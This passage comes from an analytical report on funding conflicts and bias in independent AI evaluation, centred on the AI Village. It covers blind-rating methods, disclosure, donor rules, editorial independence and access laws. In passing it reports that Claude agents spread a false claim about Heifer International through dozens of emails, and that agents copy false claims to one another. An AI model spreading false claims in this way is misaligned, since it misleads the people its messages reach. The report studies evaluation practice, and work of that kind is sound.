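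Comparing shifts also removes some other problems. If raters are harsher the second time, every developer's grades should rise by about the same amount, and the difference between developers won't change. Gemini's extra instructions and DeepSeek-V3.2's lack of screenshots could affect how those agents behave, but raters grade the same incidents in both rounds, so these differences can't cause a shift on their own.

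#### Why 80 incidents are not 80 observations

The result in the table would look convincing if every incident were independent. Suppose the change in an incident's grade between the two rounds has a standard deviation of 2 points. With 80 incidents per developer, the 0.8-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.4, which excludes zero.

But many of the incidents would come from the same agents. An agent that has recorded a false claim in its memory may repeat it for weeks. For example, the Claude agents' false claim about Heifer International began with one misrepresented reply and spread through dozens of emails. A rater who excuses the first email will probably excuse the rest.

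Statisticians adjust for this with a "design effect". If there are *m* incidents from each agent, and the correlation between changes in grade for the same agent is *ρ*, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If the 80 incidents come from four agents with 20 each, and *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 80 incidents carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The confidence interval widens to about −0.6 to 2.2, so the apparent favoritism could easily be chance.

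Grading even an unlimited number of incidents from the same agents would narrow this interval by only about 9%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having just four agents per developer. Adding agents would narrow it much more. Agents also copy false claims from one another in the group chat, so a careful study would group incidents by episode as well as by agent.

#### Whose bias the test would measure

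With outside raters, the test would measure how much a model's name affects people in general. To learn how it affects Sage's staff, researchers would need to include them as raters. Staff might remember the best-known incidents, so researchers should use ones that staff are unlikely to have seen, and a record this large should contain plenty of those.

A comparison group of outsiders with no ties to developers or Sage's funders would help explain the result. If both groups became kinder to Claude once they saw its name, the likely cause would be Claude's reputation. If only Sage's staff did, the cause could be their experience with the models, their personal ties or their funding, and the test couldn't distinguish among these. If Sage later accepted credits from one developer, researchers could repeat the test to see whether its staff had become kinder to that developer's models.

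Outsiders could also test Sage's published reports without its help. One group of raters would grade how serious each incident was from the logs, and another would grade how serious it sounded in Sage's description, both with the models' names removed. If the descriptions were consistently rated milder than the logs for Claude's incidents but not for GPT's, that would suggest description bias. The Cochrane reviewers made a similar comparison between studies' conclusions and their results.

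Raters might still recognize the models by their writing style. According to a sample analysis supplied with the dataset, Claude agents have used the word "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined. If raters often guess the developer correctly, their blind grades may already be biased, and the test will underestimate the effect of the names. Rewriting each incident in neutral language would hide the style but could change how serious the incident sounds.

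The test would also miss any bias in Sage's choice of models and goals, as well as leniency towards every developer's agents.

#### Access and money

Sage reviews each request for the dataset and asks applicants to describe their plans. It could therefore turn down a study of its own bias, though there is no sign that it has. Researchers must agree not to try to identify the people in the data, and not to train AI systems on it without written permission. They must also cite the project and tell Sage about any publications, but the listed conditions don't give Sage a right to approve them.

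A false report is less serious if the agent's instructions were misleading, so raters might also need the exact prompts, which Sage withholds from the dataset. The dataset does include the goals Sage set, which would help. Sage has also removed passwords and some personal information, and a few screenshots are missing.

AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 "to dig into the AI Village data and write up findings". A blind-rating study fits that description, and the largest grant might be just enough to pay for one. If preparing each of the 240 incidents in the example took 20 minutes, and three outside raters spent five minutes on each incident in each round, the work would take 200 hours. At $30 an hour, it would cost $6,000, provided Sage's staff did their own grading for free.

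With such a grant, however, Sage would be sponsoring a test of itself. Researchers could reduce the problem by publishing their method in advance and committing to publish the result whatever it is. Sage has asked people who find nothing interesting in the data to tell it privately, so that it can steer others away from dead ends. But in a study of bias, a finding of no difference would be as important as a finding of favoritism and should also be public.

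## Rules and arrangements that reduce the dependence

A blind rating study could reveal bias in Sage's reports, but it wouldn't address the causes. Other evaluators have rules that make them depend less on any one funder or developer, or that at least let readers see the dependence. Sage could adopt some of these rules for almost nothing, starting with a public list of its funders and any developer credits. Others would require it to spend money or give up some models. Most formal standards are written for evaluators who work inside companies, so they do little for a small group that buys ordinary access.

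### Disclosure

Disclosure lets readers compare what an organization publishes with who pays for it. This can help them notice selection bias and description bias, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

Of the three nonprofits, Epoch AI has the most detailed list. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, its clients, and what it did for them, though it may leave out contracts under $30,000.

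Readers can use the list to work out facts that Epoch AI doesn't state. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $646,000 in 2026, and Tallinn gave another $600,000 directly in January 2025. With Coefficient Giving's $47.8 million, about 98% of the money with listed amounts came from funders whose wealth comes mainly from early Anthropic investors. This isn't evidence of bias, but readers couldn't calculate that share from a list like METR's, which names funders without giving amounts.

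Sage publishes less, and in a less obvious place. In late April 2026, AI Digest's About page described Sage as a charity and invited donations, but didn't name any funders. Sage had named its main funders and their grants on Manifund, which is more than many small charities do. But that information stops in mid-2025, and a policymaker reading about the Village has no particular reason to look on Manifund.

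A short page on AI Digest's site would fix this. If Sage used Epoch AI's $70,000 threshold, its list for 2025 would probably have five names: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute, Daniel Kokotajlo and Joel Becker. Smaller donors could stay private. The page could also list developer credits and the outside employers of Sage's directors.

Disclosure is harder for evaluators who work closely with developers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the organization's information, including details of its funding and its relationships with developers. A developer may have good reason to hide that it is testing a new model, but an evaluator that keeps many such secrets can't be fully open about whom it works with. Sage has no known agreements to keep such secrets, so it has less reason to withhold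 information.

### Limits on donors and staff

METR used to accept donations from individual employees of AI developers, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It still had this rule in 2025 but has since banned these gifts altogether, though the exact date of the change is unclear. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" also covers gifts formally made by a foundation or fund on an employee's behalf, which is how wealthy people often give.

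The ban reduces the temptation to favor a developer whose employees donate heavily. Under the old rule, 40% of METR's income could have come from Anthropic employees even if Anthropic itself had paid nothing.

A nonprofit that refuses donations from Anthropic's founders and employees could forgo a lot of money, because the company's stock market listing will soon give them far more to donate. METR can probably afford to refuse after its recent fundraising, but a group of Sage's size would find it much harder to turn down a large gift.

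In 2025 the same ban would have cost Sage almost nothing. Of its known donors that year, it would clearly have excluded only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave a token amount. It also wouldn't have affected the funders with the largest known ties to Anthropic, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, because they are investors, not employees. A ban on money from large shareholders would cover that kind of stake, but it could cost Sage most of its income, depending on how Sage treated shares that a donor had already given away.

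#### Conflicts among staff

METR says it reduces staff members' conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of company ties in social media research, quotes part of METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which requires staff to write down the details of a potential conflict. They must also ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published those details.

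This is a sensible question, but METR's own staff have to answer it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) asks it about the whole field, where the same investors fund AI companies and charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman doubts that having a charity between an investor and an evaluator is enough to make the evaluator independent, and he thinks the appearance of influence matters as well as actual influence. But he offers no evidence that a particular report was wrong, and his argument can't establish which way a funder with mixed motives would influence an evaluator.

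Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, charges developers for its work. It generally asks for a fair market price, refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation.

METR and Apollo Research set different limits on what they accept from developers. METR would not accept the kind of fees Apollo charges, and Apollo might regard the free tokens METR receives as a grant. When a fee covers a defined job, both sides know what it is for and when it ends. But an evaluator that depends on fees needs developers to keep hiring it, so it has a stronger reason to please them than METR does.

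Sage could use Apollo's rule on staff without charging anyone. For example, if Aaron Ho is still both a director of Sage and an engineer at Meta, the rule would keep Ho out of decisions about Meta's agents.

### Editorial independence

Besides asking for editorial independence, Epoch AI considers whether a partner's project will improve public understanding of AI and whether it can publish the work. It makes exceptions for some unpublished work, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics.

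The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has proposed stricter terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people, including Kokotajlo, signed its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

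An evaluator could refuse the terms in the left-hand column below and ask for those on the right. The signatories call for the first and last alternatives directly. The other two follow from their request that evaluators be open about the terms of their work.

| Term to refuse | Known example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must approve the text | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Redactions for a limited time and for stated reasons |
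| The evaluator can't name the sponsor | Epoch AI's FrontierMath contract | A public statement of who paid and on what terms |
| A company can withdraw without public notice | METR's exercise with four developers | A note that a company withdrew |
| Pay depends on the findings | None known at Sage, METR or Epoch AI | A fixed fee or no fee |

These terms mainly prevent description bias, because they stop a developer from rewriting or blocking criticism. The rule on withdrawals also prevents a form of selection bias, since readers would know that a company's results were missing.

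Refusing a developer's terms can mean losing its cooperation, and METR accepted weaker terms in exchange for information it couldn't have obtained otherwise. Sage has less to lose because it can run the Village on models that anyone can buy. It could announce now that it will never give a developer the right to approve its reports. Sage would give up nothing today by doing this, and it would find it harder to agree to such approval later if a developer offered a large amount of credits.

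Contract terms can't stop evaluators from hoping to be invited back. The signatories want evaluators to be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering report. But a company can still punish a critic by choosing someone else next time, and it may be impossible to prove why.

### The AEF-1 standard

The forum also has a general standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, which includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI models, founded and chairs the forum. The standard appeared on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early users.

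Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organization or finances. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity held by close family, and must say whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules have large gaps. The employment question covers only current employment, so an evaluator who left the company last month or expects a job there next month can answer "no". By comparison, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't explicitly bar one developer from controlling an evaluator that assesses its rival, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held.

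In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, an evaluator who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could answer "no" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR seems to have disclosed the talks in the same assessment, since Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures there. The checklist did not require this disclosure, so a less careful organization could have filled it in just as accurately without telling readers about the talks.

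Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. This is the gap that matters most for Sage, because Sage could probably give reassuring answers about ownership and employment without mentioning that the couple behind its largest funder were early investors in Anthropic. A director's job at Meta might not appear either, since a director isn't necessarily working on the evaluation. If Sage used AEF-1, it would need to add its funders and their known investments for the checklist to be of much use to readers.

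### More varied money

A nonprofit can more easily criticize a company its funder favors if it can survive without that funder. Funding from varied sources should reduce both kinds of bias, but only if the funders don't all want the same thing.

Sage would need to raise a lot more from other sources to depend much less on its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving gave $700,000, the middle of the range it indicated for 2025, Sage would need $1.4 million from others to reduce Coefficient Giving's share of its funding to a third. The other known gifts that year came to less than $500,000.

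#### Funders outside AI safety

METR's largest early grant came from donors to the Audacious Project, who support many causes. The project's other grantees in 2024 included the Great Barrier Reef Foundation and an Argentine team of forensic anthropologists, according to METR. Donors with such broad interests are less likely than AI safety funders to share one view of what agents will do.

These donors may still have money in AI. Bill Gates's fortune came from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and MacKenzie Scott's came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Both are donors to the Audacious Project, Gates through the Gates Foundation. Very large donors often have ties to technology companies, so Sage would have trouble finding several with no stake in AI. It could more realistically look for donors with stakes in different companies.

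Broader funding would also help with critics who distrust the AI safety community. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work. Sage's founders and funders have ties to the same movement, so Sage could face similar criticism regardless of what it publishes.

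#### Governments

METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI, but the contract provides only a small part of METR's income. METR also thanks the UK's AI Security Institute for funding. Epoch AI has advised the AI Office and the UK's technology department. None of this suggests that government money has replaced private donations at either group.

Governments have interests too, though they have no shares to protect as an investor does. A government may prefer reassuring results if it wants to attract AI companies, or alarming ones if it has just passed a strict law. A new government may also cancel the work. Contracts that require secrecy would suit the Village poorly because it publishes nearly everything.

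#### Pooled industry money

Developers could pay for outside tests through a shared fund, so that no company pays its own evaluator directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and small to support the field, and proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, start such a fund. If five companies contributed equally, each would supply only 20% of the money and couldn't stop the payments by itself, so an evaluator would have less reason to favor any one of them.

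But all five might still want lenient evaluators, and an industry group could easily choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. That body's independence would depend on who appointed its leaders and who paid for it. Either arrangement would probably favor formal safety assessments over experiments such as having a group of agents sell merchandise.

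#### Grants for compute

A grant for computing costs, like Epoch AI's, can replace developer credits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $170,000 grant to Sage in 2025 would have covered the Village's running costs for 17 months at the June 2026 rate, but less than five months at the estimated August rate. Sage could avoid becoming more dependent on Coefficient Giving by asking smaller funders to pay for models and using its largest grant for other costs.

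### Access by right

Evaluators would have less reason to please developers if a law or binding agreement guaranteed their access. For now, developers grant the closest access by invitation. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are good, but Anthropic wrote them and chose the evaluators.

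A lab can also deliver less access than it promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but said the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Sage and similar groups could do nothing about that because a pledge gives them no enforceable right.

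#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to giving outside groups a right to model access. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. They also promise not to take legal action over the testing or the publication of its results if evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' data.

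This could help an experimenter, but the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The access is for studying large-scale risks, and each developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so Sage could apply for access but couldn't demand it. A developer can also skip this step for a model it has shown to be as safe as one already assessed.

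Developers must describe their outside evaluations in the reports they prepare under the Code, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on who should count as a suitable evaluator. Strict qualifications would protect developers from careless testing but could exclude a small, unconventional group.

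The Commission has stronger powers to evaluate models itself. Under draft rules, it could examine a model's parameters and the systems that run it, and use every level of access the developer gives its own staff. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, supported this because testing through an API can miss serious risks. Sage could benefit only if the Commission appointed Sage as an expert or published its own findings.

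#### Safe harbor

A research safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would agree not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical one, it would also agree not to suspend their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, to stop developers from picking only friendly researchers. Researchers could also appeal suspensions.

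The technical safe harbor would help Sage more than the legal one. A developer is unlikely to sue over emails that its own model wrote, but it might close the account that sent them. Protection from suspension would also let Sage set goals that tempt agents to behave badly, which would reduce selection bias in its goals. Developers would worry about criminals posing as researchers, so the protection would have to require registration and some limits on what agents can do.

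Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reported on a workshop with researchers from Stanford and MIT that called for legal protections for outside evaluators. In the keynote, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticized companies for writing their own tests and grading themselves.

#### Audit laws in the United States

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers many American proposals for outside assessment, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

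The Illinois law probably won't help the Village directly. Sage doesn't train frontier models, so it has no audit to arrange. The law requires frontier developers to admit one auditor each year, but it doesn't give other researchers a right to use the developers' models. Published audit findings could help Sage indirectly by showing whether a developer's own tests agree with what the Village's staff have seen.

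### Open-weight models

A developer can't change or withdraw an open-weight model that an experimenter has already downloaded, even after an unfavorable report. The developer can only refuse to release the next version or release it under a stricter license.

Experiments on such a model are also easier to repeat. Another group can use the same parameters years later and start ten copies with empty memories, which would help show whether a habit comes from the model or from one agent's history. They still couldn't repeat a week in the Village exactly, because websites change, the other agents respond differently, and models choose their words partly at random.

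Running a large model takes expensive hardware. DeepSeek-V3.2 has about 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That is more than eight graphics chips with 80 gigabytes apiece can hold, so a small charity would normally rent the model from a hosting company. It would then depend on a supplier again, but it could switch hosts if one refused its business. It would also need to record which version it used, since some hosts compress models to save money, which can change how the models behave.

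Replacing all closed models would avoid one source of bias but do more harm by ruining the Village as a comparison of leading developers. Without Claude, GPT and Gemini, it would lose about three-quarters of its agents, including the strongest models, which many of Sage's readers use and policymakers most want to understand.

Open-weight models would be more useful as a fixed point of comparison. Sage could keep one open model in the Village for years and regularly start a new copy with no memories. If new copies suddenly did better at their tasks, the scaffold or the other agents would probably be the cause, since the model's parameters would be the same. Sage could then judge more fairly how much of the improvement in each new Claude, GPT or Gemini agent came from the developer's work.
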